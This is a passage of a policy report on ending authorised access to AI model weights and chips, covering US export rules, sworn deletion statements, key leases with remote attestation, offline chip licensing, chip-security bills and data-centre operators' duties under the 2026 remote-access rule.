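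Defence technology has a stricter regime, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. A US company needs a technical-assistance agreement, approved by the State Department, to teach a foreign partner how to build or use military equipment. The company must notify the department in writing at least 30 days before the agreement expires (section 124.6). Clauses that refer to the US government stay binding afterwards (section 124.8), including the ban on passing technical data to anyone the department hasn't authorised. These rules would apply to a model only if it counted as defence technical data. Advance notice is still a useful idea, because it gives an official a date to start asking questions, but it doesn't prove that the partner has returned or destroyed anything.

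Model weights briefly had their own export control category. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips and certain model weights. The rule created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 for unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Exporters use an item's ECCN to identify which controls apply to it. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, BIS under the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

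4E091, the only US export category written for model weights, then stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that it was unclear during that period which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied. BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that introduced controls on remote access to advanced chips. So nobody ever had to show under 4E091 that an authorisation had ended.

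Export law can still apply to weights after the removal. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models came while BIS wasn't enforcing 4E091. But a developer that sends weights abroad now has to look for its rules in its own contract, or in whatever the government orders about that particular model, instead of in a general category.

### When the signatory is dishonest

Defenders of the legal approach can accept that somebody willing to keep a forbidden copy is also willing to sign a false form, and still argue that legal penalties weaken the incentive to keep one. A false sworn statement is itself a crime, and the person who signs it can be liable as well as the company. Inspections and colleagues who know about the copy make discovery more likely.

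As a rough illustration, suppose a secret copy is worth $5 million to the evaluator's firm and the penalty is $20 million. Keeping the copy is profitable on average unless the chance of discovery is above 25%. If the chance is only 5%, the penalty has to exceed $100 million, which a firm of a dozen people could never pay. Wilf-Townsend accepts the standard economic argument for raising penalties when many offenders escape, but insists that penalties bear some relation to the harm. Bankruptcy limits fines but not prison sentences, and wilful violations of US export law carry up to 20 years in prison, which is a good reason to have an individual sign under penalty of perjury.

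Everalbum's case was mild by this measure. The company lost the models and the data, but according to *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, a commentary by the law firm Akin Gump, it owed no damages and would face civil penalties only if it violated the order.

Whistle-blowers are most likely to expose a retained copy when many people know about it. If all twelve people at the firm know of the copy, and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 31%. If an engineer keeps a copy and tells nobody, there is no colleague who can report it. Legal duties therefore work best against a company that keeps a model as a matter of policy, and poorly against an employee acting alone, such as the apparent source of the Mistral leak. Penalties also do nothing about a forgotten backup, because nobody is deciding to keep it.

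The evidence on how people behave comes mostly from cases involving personal data, and much of it supports the sceptics. In March 2018 Facebook announced that Cambridge Analytica and others had certified that they had destroyed data taken from its users, but that it had since received reports that some of the data survived. Cambridge Analytica denied having kept it. The reports came from journalists working with a former insider, Christopher Wylie, whom Facebook listed among those who had given the certifications. If the reports were right, the certifications did not ensure that the data was destroyed, and it took a whistle-blower to reveal this.

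Wilf-Townsend recounts that, according to the FTC, Amazon repeatedly discovered over several years that it had not deleted location data after customers asked it to, and each time it failed to fix the problem. Amazon had ample resources to fix it, so this was neglect. Cases like this are known because they became public, while companies that delete everything on time don't make news, so nobody can use these cases to estimate how often deletion fails.

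A developer could still write a much better contract than the published ones, largely by borrowing from the Everalbum order. For the evaluator's transfer in mid-April, it could require a running list of every device that receives the weights and a sworn statement from a named director by 5 June, with any exception explained. It could also reserve the right to examine machines and interview staff for two years, and require notice if the firm is sold or closes. A firm of a dozen people that wants more work from the developer would probably agree to these terms. But the customers with the best reasons for holding weights themselves are often the least able to let a private company in to check. An intelligence agency, for example, probably wouldn't sign, and the developer's inspectors might not have the security clearance to enter the room where the weights are.

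## The case for building expiry into keys and chips

A customer who won't let inspectors in might still accept technical limits on access. The developer could supply the weights in a form that works only while somebody keeps renewing permission, and a chipmaker could sell chips on similar terms. Access would then end without a renewal, whatever the customer did or forgot to do. Legal penalties can't prevent forgotten backups, but this approach would make them harmless if they were encrypted and the key was out of reach.

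As with short-lived credentials, access ends rather than continues if the grantor forgets to act. That is clearly the better mistake for an unreleased model with dangerous abilities, but it might not be for a hospital that relies on its model at night.

### Leasing the key to a model

A key lease is a decryption key that the grantor releases for a limited time, after which the user's machine has to request it again. Suppose the developer had set up one-hour leases in mid-April, when it copied its model onto the evaluator's eight rented servers:

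1. The developer encrypts the weights and copies only the encrypted file to the servers. The key stays with a key service, a computer run by the developer or a trusted third party.
2. When a server starts, its chips record a hash of each piece of software as it loads. They put the hashes in a report, add a random number that the key service has just sent, and sign the report with a private key built in at the factory. This is remote attestation. The random number stops anyone from submitting an old report.
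3. The key service checks the signature, compares the hashes with a list of approved software, and looks up the firm's grant in the access register. If everything is in order, it releases the decryption key for one hour, scrambled so that only the approved software on that server can read it.
4. The software decrypts the weights inside protected memory, which even the machine's administrator can't read. The evaluators send questions in and get answers out.
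5. Before the hour is up, the software requests another lease. If the key service refuses, the software erases the key and the decrypted weights when the hour ends.

At 16:30 on 29 May the key service issues a last lease of 30 minutes. From 17:00 it refuses every request, and the servers hold only a file they can't open. The service logs when each server's last lease ran out and which requests it refused afterwards. If the developer had instead cut the firm off without warning on 3 May, the model could have kept running for up to an hour.

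A decryption key is only a number and can't expire by itself. The software on the server enforces the time limit, so the developer has to vet that software and be sure that the server is running it unaltered. The software also needs a clock that the firm can't set back. The developer could avoid the need for a clock by leasing the key for a set amount of use, such as 10,000 answers, which the software would count. The firm couldn't get extra use by restarting the server, because the restarted software would have no key and would need a new lease.

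The chip's private signing key must also stay secret. Someone who extracted it could forge a valid attestation report on an ordinary computer, and the key service would then send the decryption key to a machine with no protected memory.

The most demanding condition is that nobody decrypts the weights outside protected memory, because a lease has no effect on a decrypted copy. If the approved software had let the firm's engineer save his compressed version as an ordinary file, that file would still run in June on any suitable machine without a key. A developer that starts leasing keys this year also can't recall weights it sent out unencrypted last year.

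This is awkward for the evaluators, who asked for the weights to study the model's inner workings. They need to write their own programs to read the weights, and such programs can usually save them too. The developer could vet every program, which would be slow, or use software that encrypts whatever the programs save and lets out only small results such as scores and charts. Key leases suit a customer who only wants to run a model, such as the hospital, much better than one who wants to study how it works.

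Most of the parts are already on the market. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), notes that some versions of the necessary chip features are commonplace because they also improve cybersecurity. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, builds protected memory and attestation into its recent chips, a combination the industry calls "confidential computing". Microsoft's Azure Key Vault can withhold a key until a machine's attestation report meets a set policy, and Amazon's key service can do the same for isolated virtual machines called Nitro Enclaves. In 2025 Google announced that customers would be able to run its Gemini models in their own data centres on Nvidia chips with confidential computing, so at least one large developer considers the protection good enough for weights on customers' premises.

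*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that confidential computing on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. A terabyte of weights doesn't fit in the memory of one GPU, so anyone planning a key lease for a model of that size should first check whether their GPUs support confidential computing for such jobs.

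### Licensing the chip itself

A key lease protects one model but leaves the 64 chips free to run any other. Offline licensing would cover the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would work, drawing on a 2024 paper by Kulp and others at RAND. The issuer sends a licence, a small signed file that permits a stated amount of work. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the count reaches the limit, the chip shuts down or slows until it receives a new licence. The chip can check the signature by itself, so a technician could carry the licence into a building with no internet connection.

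A chip that does 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, would take 2.6 million seconds, or about 30 days, to use up a licence for 2.6 × 10^21 operations. If the issuer decides to cut off the user an hour after granting the licence, the chip can still run at full speed for about 30 days.

A planned ending does not avoid this delay, because counting operations is a good way to limit how much computing a user gets but a poor way to enforce a date. Three such licences would cover the evaluator's 90-day term exactly if the chips ran at full speed, but chips spend a lot of time waiting for data or standing idle. At 40% of full speed, each licence lasts 75 days, so the chips would start their second licence on 15 May and could keep working at that pace until late July, two months after the authorisation expired. A chip that is switched off keeps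 its allowance indefinitely.

O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities that a meter could count, including elapsed time, energy and the amount of data moved to memory. One design they describe counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because these are fairly easy to track and hard to tamper with. Cycles continue while the chip waits for data, so they track calendar time more closely than operations do, but they stop when the power is off. A meter that counted elapsed time would enforce an expiry date directly, but it would presumably need a clock on the chip that keeps running without outside power and that the owner can't adjust.

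Shorter licences reduce the delay but need more renewals. The table is for 100,000 chips running at full speed. Each chip renews its licence after using half its allowance, and the new licence replaces whatever remains of the old one.

| Longest run after a refusal | Operations per licence | Licences issued per year | Breakdown at the issuer that lawful users can sit out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^18 | 1.75 billion | 30 minutes |
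| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^19 | 73 million | 12 hours |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^21 | 2.4 million | 15 days |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10^21 | 0.8 million | 45 days |

Issuing enough licences is probably manageable, since even the hourly scheme needs only about 56 signatures a second, which one ordinary server can produce. The last column matters more. With one-day licences, a 12-hour breakdown at the issuer would start shutting down chips that are fully authorised, and a site without an internet connection would need somebody to bring in new licences twice a day. With 30-day licences, lawful users would hardly notice a week's breakdown, but a user whose access the issuer had revoked might have a month of computing left. Any increase in licence length that gives lawful users more protection from breakdowns also gives revoked users more time. O'Gara and colleagues leave the right length as an open question.

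The issuer also has less evidence of its own than with a key lease. It can show that it has issued no licence since a certain date, and how many operations the last licence allowed. It can't tell whether the chip has used up those operations unless the chip sends back a signed meter reading or somebody checks the machine's workload through compute accounting.

### How the proposals differ

The 2024 RAND paper looks for chip features that might let American companies sell abroad some chips that would otherwise need an export licence. O'Gara and colleagues also start with the problem of diverted and stolen chips. Offline licensing would make a smuggled chip much less valuable, because the chip would stop working within weeks of leaving its authorised owner. Their report came out of an August 2024 workshop with researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It describes a range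 of mechanisms as options for governments and developers, and lists unsolved problems for each.

Petrie and colleagues, in work commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, propose a single device that could do nearly all of this. They would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which handles everything entering or leaving the chip. It could require a valid licence for computations above a certain size. It could also encrypt a model's weights before they leave the chip, so that only certain other devices of the same kind could decrypt them. That would meet the condition a key lease depends on, because the evaluator's engineer could make his compressed version but never save it in readable form.

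The guarantee processor would also need a regular software update, for example every three months, and would block the chip if it didn't get one. At that interval, a chip could keep running after authorisation ended for about as long as the evaluator's entire term, though whoever sets the rules could shorten the interval. Petrie and colleagues also want the device to support permanent access. A state that leads in AI could give a rival permanent use of a model on the rival's own chips, with a guarantee that the rival can't copy the model and that nobody can withdraw it. A grantor would therefore have to check each device's configuration before relying on it to end access.

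*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would stop anyone in the world from training models with more than a set amount of computing. Offline licensing is one of several tools for this, along with caps on a chip's operations, registers of chips, export controls and limits on chip production. A pause would work like an ordinary revocation, except that the issuers would refuse licences to everyone at once.

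Shorter licences make it harder to complete a large training run after a pause begins. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 operations as one threshold for a training run. Fewer than 4,000 chips with fresh 30-day licences would have enough allowance left to complete a run of that size, compared with about 116,000 chips with fresh one-day licences. But a licence short enough for an effective pause would leave every lawful user dependent on an issuer that can't be out of service for even a day.

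### What exists and what needs new chips

Signed files use everyday cryptography, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that Intel already sells licences that unlock some functions of its processors. Modern GPUs track many of the quantities a meter might count. Secure boot, a common feature that stops a device from starting with unauthorised software, is in effect a crude version of the throttling a licence would need.

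Nobody has yet combined these parts in a way that the chip's owner can't defeat. The meter has to stay correct when somebody tampers with it, the chip has to keep a record of its last licence while the power is off, and the casing has to resist drills and probes. Most of this would require new chips or enclosures. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the mechanisms that involve hardware changes are the least ready. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies they cover have yet to be built or stress-tested, and they expect that people will be able to get around the on-chip ones until research makes substantial progress.

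Petrie and colleagues think the key components could arrive "in the coming years", mainly because developers want better protection for their models and because of US export controls. They are confident that some version of their device is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. Even a finished design would take time to have an effect, since manufacturers would have to add it to their chips and customers would have to buy those chips.

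### Tampering, forgery and breakdowns

Chip security has traditionally protected a chip's owner from outsiders. With offline licensing, the attacker may be the owner, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as they like. O'Gara and colleagues mention that an owner could tamper with the meter, bypass the throttling, or cut the power to make either easier. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, an enclosure would wipe the chip's secret keys if it detected interference, and could also blow many microscopic fuses, permanently ruining the chip. O'Gara and colleagues favour several layers of defence in case one fails.

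How strong the protection must be depends on who owns the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale that runs from attackers who spend little and greatly fear discovery to attackers who spend heavily and don't mind being discovered. A small evaluator that wants more work from the developer is near the first end, and fairly modest protection would probably be enough to make it comply. A government that has seized a data centre is at the other end. Petrie and colleagues want their device to withstand even an attacker of that kind, but there is no evidence yet that it could. An attacker who learns how to open one chip may also be able to use the same method on thousands.

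Forged licences are the easiest attack to prevent. The issuer signs each licence, and the chip checks the signature with a public key stored in memory that nobody can alter. The issuer also numbers the licences, and the chip rejects old numbers so that an owner can't use the same licence twice. Each licence names the device it is for, which stops an owner from using it on many chips. These defences are convincing as long as the issuer's private key stays secret. Anyone who stole that key could sign valid licences for any chip that holds the matching public key, and the issuer couldn't simply replace the public key because nobody can alter the memory it is stored in.

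Critics also worry about lawful users. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects, in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, that the same chips go into hospitals, infrastructure and government systems in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could disable them all. To guard against abuse, Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Petrie and colleagues would keep the part that destroys keys or chips separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A licence could also slow a chip down instead of stopping it, so that a hospital's system would keep running, but slowly.

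These replies help against abuse by one official or one hacker, but a chip that stops when its licence runs out will still stop if the issuer goes bankrupt, loses its records or makes a clerical error. Longer licences allow more time to fix such problems, but they also mean a longer delay when the issuer wants to end access.

Older chips without the feature would still work, so a user who lost a licence could switch to them, at least for a job that a few thousand older chips can handle. Baker and colleagues say that insecure chips may need replacing, but they also describe devices that an operator could add to existing machines, such as taps that record the data passing between chips. Those devices could reveal that a chip was still in use, but whoever controlled the building would have to stop it.

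### Chip-security bills in the United States

The American debate began with a proposal close to offline licensing and has since moved away from it. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, told Reuters (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*) that he was planning a bill to track chips after their sale and stop them from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls.

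The Chip Security Act, which he introduced that May with the Republican Bill Huizenga and others, was already milder. Its original text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) only asked officials to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy still objected, calling this a kill switch.

By March 2026 the bill contained a clause to ensure that security mechanisms don't affect how a chip functions, according to FDD Action's *Support H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act* (2026), a campaign page in favour of the bill. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that a House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March. In June, Huizenga offered a version for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would require, within a year of becoming law, a way of checking whether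 exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination. It also states more explicitly that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It exempts chips inside the United States, so it wouldn't have applied to the evaluator's 64 chips if the cloud company kept them there.

Under Huizenga's text, exporters could satisfy the requirement with site visits, signed confirmations from a trusted company, or timed signals. With timed signals, a server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, since the connection might just be poor. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators treat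 an inconclusive result as a warning sign.

Location checks can show that a chip has left Malaysia, but not whether its user's authorisation has expired. A chip that stays in the right building after the authorisation ends gives the same reply as before. The checks would help if the user had to return the chips, or if the issuer renewed the licence only after confirming where the chip was.

Chipmakers have moved towards accepting location checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill's requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this".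 Foster is the only source for this. He said Nvidia never put it in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests to confirm it.

Nvidia's own products support his account, though. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that in late 2025 the company was developing optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays and relies on the chip's confidential-computing functions. Nvidia planned to start with the Blackwell generation and was looking at ways to support older chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, says working prototypes already exist on the older H100.

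On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool reports which chips a customer has and where they are, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Politics heavily influenced the timing, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to testify in Congress after reports of his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, a former executive at an Nvidia customer under investigation for smuggling chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes Nvidia's openness to export limits as a notable shift. Nothing in the announcement would let Nvidia turn a chip off, and the company has denied Chinese suspicions that its location software could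 serve as a backdoor.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December. The Senate's version of the defence bill included it in November, along with two other bills on chip exports and chipmaking equipment, but the Trump administration had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final text and that lawmakers were still circulating revised wording. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the proposals would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). His estimate may be optimistic, since his group campaigns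 on AI security.

Foster still plans to pursue his original idea through a stricter bill in 2027, which would require licences to operate advanced chips and have each chip verify its licence before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). His party will control the House from January, which should help him get a hearing. He would still have to persuade colleagues who spent 2026 adding language to the current bill to make clear that it doesn't require a kill switch.

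## The case for making data-centre operators answerable for rented computing

Nobody yet sells an AI chip that stops working when its licence expires, but data-centre operators can already shut chips off. Some people would therefore make the company that rents out the chips responsible for ending access and documenting that it has ended. That company has a contract with each customer, meters their use for billing, and can shut down their machines from its own console without new hardware or the customer's help. A regulator would also have fewer parties to watch, since one operator may serve hundreds of customers.

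The best argument for this view is that computing, unlike a file, can't be copied. While one customer has a whole chip, nobody else can use it, and unused hours can't be saved for later. An operator with 64 chips can supply at most 1,536 chip-hours a day. Its customers' hours and the idle hours must add up to that total, so a checker can look for unexplained hours.

Operators also lose money when a former customer keeps using chips without paying, so they have a commercial reason to notice this kind of overrun. The incentive reverses when the customer is still paying but is no longer authorised. At $2 per chip-hour, 500 chips bring in about $8.8 million a year, and an operator who investigates that customer may lose the income. This is the main reason to make the duty a legal one.

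### How a rental or research allocation ends

Amazon's AWS rents out groups of AI chips, called Capacity Blocks, for fixed periods that customers book in advance. Under the terms AWS published in 2025, it begins shutting down the customer's machines 30 minutes before the block ends, whether or not their work has finished. The machines' built-in disks are encrypted, and AWS destroys the keys at shutdown. Files the customer put in AWS's separate storage services stay there until the customer deletes them or closes the account. The customer can reopen a closed account for 90 days, after which AWS deletes what is left. Microsoft's Azure waits 30 to 90 days before deleting the data of a cancelled subscription.

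Public research centres are more lenient. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility in Tennessee, which runs the Frontier supercomputer, gives each project a quota of computing time and an end date. Under its 2025 policies, a project that uses up its quota can still run jobs, but Oak Ridge ranks them as if they had joined the queue 30 days later, or 365 days later once the project has used more than 125% of its quota. After the end date, Oak Ridge keeps the project's files for 90 days by default, and a member can ask for a temporary account extension to collect them.

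Stored files therefore tend to remain for some time after computing stops, which tends to happen abruptly. If the evaluator in the invented case had closed an AWS account on 29 May, any weights left in storage could have stayed there until 27 August, and until then the firm could have reopened the account and retrieved them. A regulator should ask when the last job ran and when the last file was deleted, and shouldn't treat an exhausted quota as the end of access.

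### The US rule on remote access

The United States has now put part of this duty into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented on it. US law already required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, but Chinese companies could apparently rent the same chips elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres opened there to serve that demand.

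Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give certain customers access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance). These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore covered.

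The agency measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100's TPP is about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. TechCrunch arrived at the same figure, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The evaluator's 64 chips would be far below the threshold even if the firm were Chinese. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, since the abandoned Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice that much TPP without a licence in a low-volume order.

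TPP measures how much hardware a customer can access, but not for how long. On a plain reading, a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for one weekend is above the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year is below it, although the second gets about 160 times as much computing.

Splitting a customer's chips between buildings doesn't keep it under the limit if the buildings are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether an operator must count separate customers' chips together. WilmerHale write of the access that covered "companies" receive, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) uses the singular, "a company". Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 chips each would be over the limit on the first reading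 and under it on the second, so a cautious operator would add them together.

An operator also has to consider whom its direct customer serves. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule applies when a customer uses the chips to train or supply models for covered companies. "Knowledge" includes awareness that such use is highly probable, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking.

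The one exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or posts for users of shops and social media. The data centre must provide the computing only for that purpose, someone must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system must not generate new content. A Chinese retailer could start by ranking products on 2,000 chips and later use some of them to train a chatbot. Its exemption would then end, but the operator's bill would not show the change.

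### When permission ends without a date

Under Section 744.24, permission depends on who uses the chips, not on a fixed term for each customer, so it can lapse years after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys 2,000 chips in 2027 to serve local banks, and in 2029 rents 1,000 of them to a company with a Chinese parent. It needs a licence before that rental begins, even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale reports that BIS counts the change of use as a transfer within the country. The duty to get a licence falls on whoever possesses the chips or is responsible for them, including an operator that had no part in importing them. American-owned data centres are not exempt.

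A takeover could presumably have the same effect. If a Chinese group bought one of the data centre's Singaporean customers, the operator's permission would end because of a change in a share register that the operator doesn't keep. The customer's log-ins, payments and jobs might not change. An access register with only names and end dates would miss the takeover, so it also needs to include each customer's ultimate parent, which somebody has to recheck periodically.

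BIS leaves much of the enforcement to chip suppliers. A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that a later switch to covered use will need authorisation. According to the National Law Review summary, BIS also expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the matter before shipping. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the supplier is also presumed in that case to know of a prohibited use. This gives the rule some force abroad, because a data centre that hides its customers may be unable to buy the next generation of chips.

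### What operators must do by 17 February 2027

Some data centres were already renting more than the threshold amount to covered companies before the rule came out. The Bureau of Industry and Security says those that want to continue must obtain a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027, "or face future export restrictions". It will decide applications case by case.

An operator can also stop providing access, but the passage on the 90 days describes no sworn statement, report or inspection that would show it has done so. The National Law Review summary lists several filings the rule requires, such as monthly reports on some shipments and a notice for recommender systems, but none of them records the end of a customer's access. If BIS heard nothing from an operator in late February, it would therefore have to ask whether the operator had cut back a customer's access, had never had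 such a customer, or was ignoring the rule.

The provision has other gaps. WilmerHale point out that it doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would release an existing data centre from. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days, and that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need.

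The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month which chips it shipped, how many, and to whom. An investigator could later use these reports to count the chips in a building without relying on the operator.

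### Conditions on chips sold to China

The US Bureau of Industry and Security had already put a duty of this kind on operators inside China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published on 15 January 2026, allows case-by-case review of applications to export certain AI chips to China and Macau. One condition is that the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" customer checks to "screen and prevent unauthorized remote access". Other conditions include a check on every shipment before it leaves the United States and a cap on total shipments of a product to China and Macau, set at 50% of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States.

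An American official can check the 50% limit from the seller's shipping records. If the seller has shipped 400,000 chips for use in the United States, it may send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. The condition on remote access is much harder to check, because the company that has to comply keeps the customer lists and log-in records in China. The condition also sets no deadline for cutting off a remote user who becomes a prohibited party after gaining access, though the word "prevent" probably covers that case.

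### Whether the earlier law already covered rentals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains that some of the rentals were already unlawful before November 2026 under an older licensing requirement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* traces that requirement to November 2023, when section 744.23 began to require a licence for chips sent to third countries "for an entity that is headquartered in" China or another covered country. BIS gave the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China but located abroad. It now also applies the phrase to chips that somebody else owns, if a Chinese company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, using more than half of the data centre's total computing power. BIS urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

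Several lawyers question this position. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calls it retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley cites a January 2009 advisory opinion which concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed that opinion in 2014. Wiley infers that before the new rule, US controls did not bar data centres from serving Chinese customers remotely.

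The agency's statements in between were ambiguous. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it described supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. This was a warning, not a general ban. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", it did not require them to stop ongoing use of their chips. That guidance dealt with licences for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, so it doesn't settle the question of rentals, but an operator could easily have read it as permission to carry on.

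BIS's authority is also in doubt. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed the change. Congress hasn't passed the bill. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and has avoided openly regulating a service by attaching the licence to a transfer of chips. That reasoning is most convincing for new shipments and looks weakest for existing data centres, where the chips were in place before the rule and their use hasn't changed since.

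The dispute affects what evidence operators will produce. Suppose an operator has rented 60% of its chips to a Chinese company since 2024. A full record of how it ended that rental in February 2027 would also show when the rental began and how large it was, which under BIS's interpretation would document a violation. A lawyer might well advise the operator to prove the ending with as few documents as possible. BIS could get better records by promising not to pursue past rentals that operators disclose in full, but the law firms report no such promise in its request for voluntary self-disclosures.

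### Cutting a customer back

A hypothetical operator in Thailand has 3,000 H100s, 2,000 at one site and 1,000 at another, joined by a link fast enough for jobs to run across both. Since early 2026, a Singapore company with a Chinese parent has rented 900 chips at the first site and 300 at the second, which total 19.2 million TPP. The customer uses 40% of the operator's computing, so it isn't the "primary" user under the older test, but the computing it rents is well above the new threshold. The operator decides not to apply for a licence.

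Giving the customer 600 chips at each site would bring each site down to 9.6 million TPP, but the sites are linked, so their combined total would still count. The operator could take the customer down to 750 chips, which is about 12 million TPP, but a small error in the count, or another customer with a Chinese parent, would then put the total over the limit. The operator therefore chooses 700 chips, or 11.2 million TPP, so it has to take back 500.

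The operator lowers the customer's quota in the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. This may stop new jobs without ending those already running, as happened with log-in sessions in the evaluator's case. To move a training run from 1,200 chips to 700, the customer has to save its progress, stop, and restart, so the operator gives it notice and, at the deadline, shuts down whatever is still running on the other 500.

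The customer can train models during the notice period. In 90 days, 1,200 H100s running at 40% of peak speed do about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, more than a third of the 10^25 that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a possible limit for a training run. The customer keeps any model trained in that time.

In March a BIS official asks the operator to show that it complied. These records together would make a convincing answer:

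- A list of all 3,000 chips by serial number and location, which the official can compare with the suppliers' invoices.
- The amended contract, and the scheduler's time-stamped entry for the new quota, with the name of the person who made the change.
- Job records from January to March showing which chips each job used. They should show the last job on each of the 500 chips and any later requests that the scheduler refused.
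- Network settings that show whether the two sites were still linked.
- The ownership file for every customer, with the ultimate parent and the date when somebody last checked it, and statements from resellers about whom they serve.
- Contracts for the next users of the 500 chips.
- Power readings for each rack, and electricity bills from the utility.

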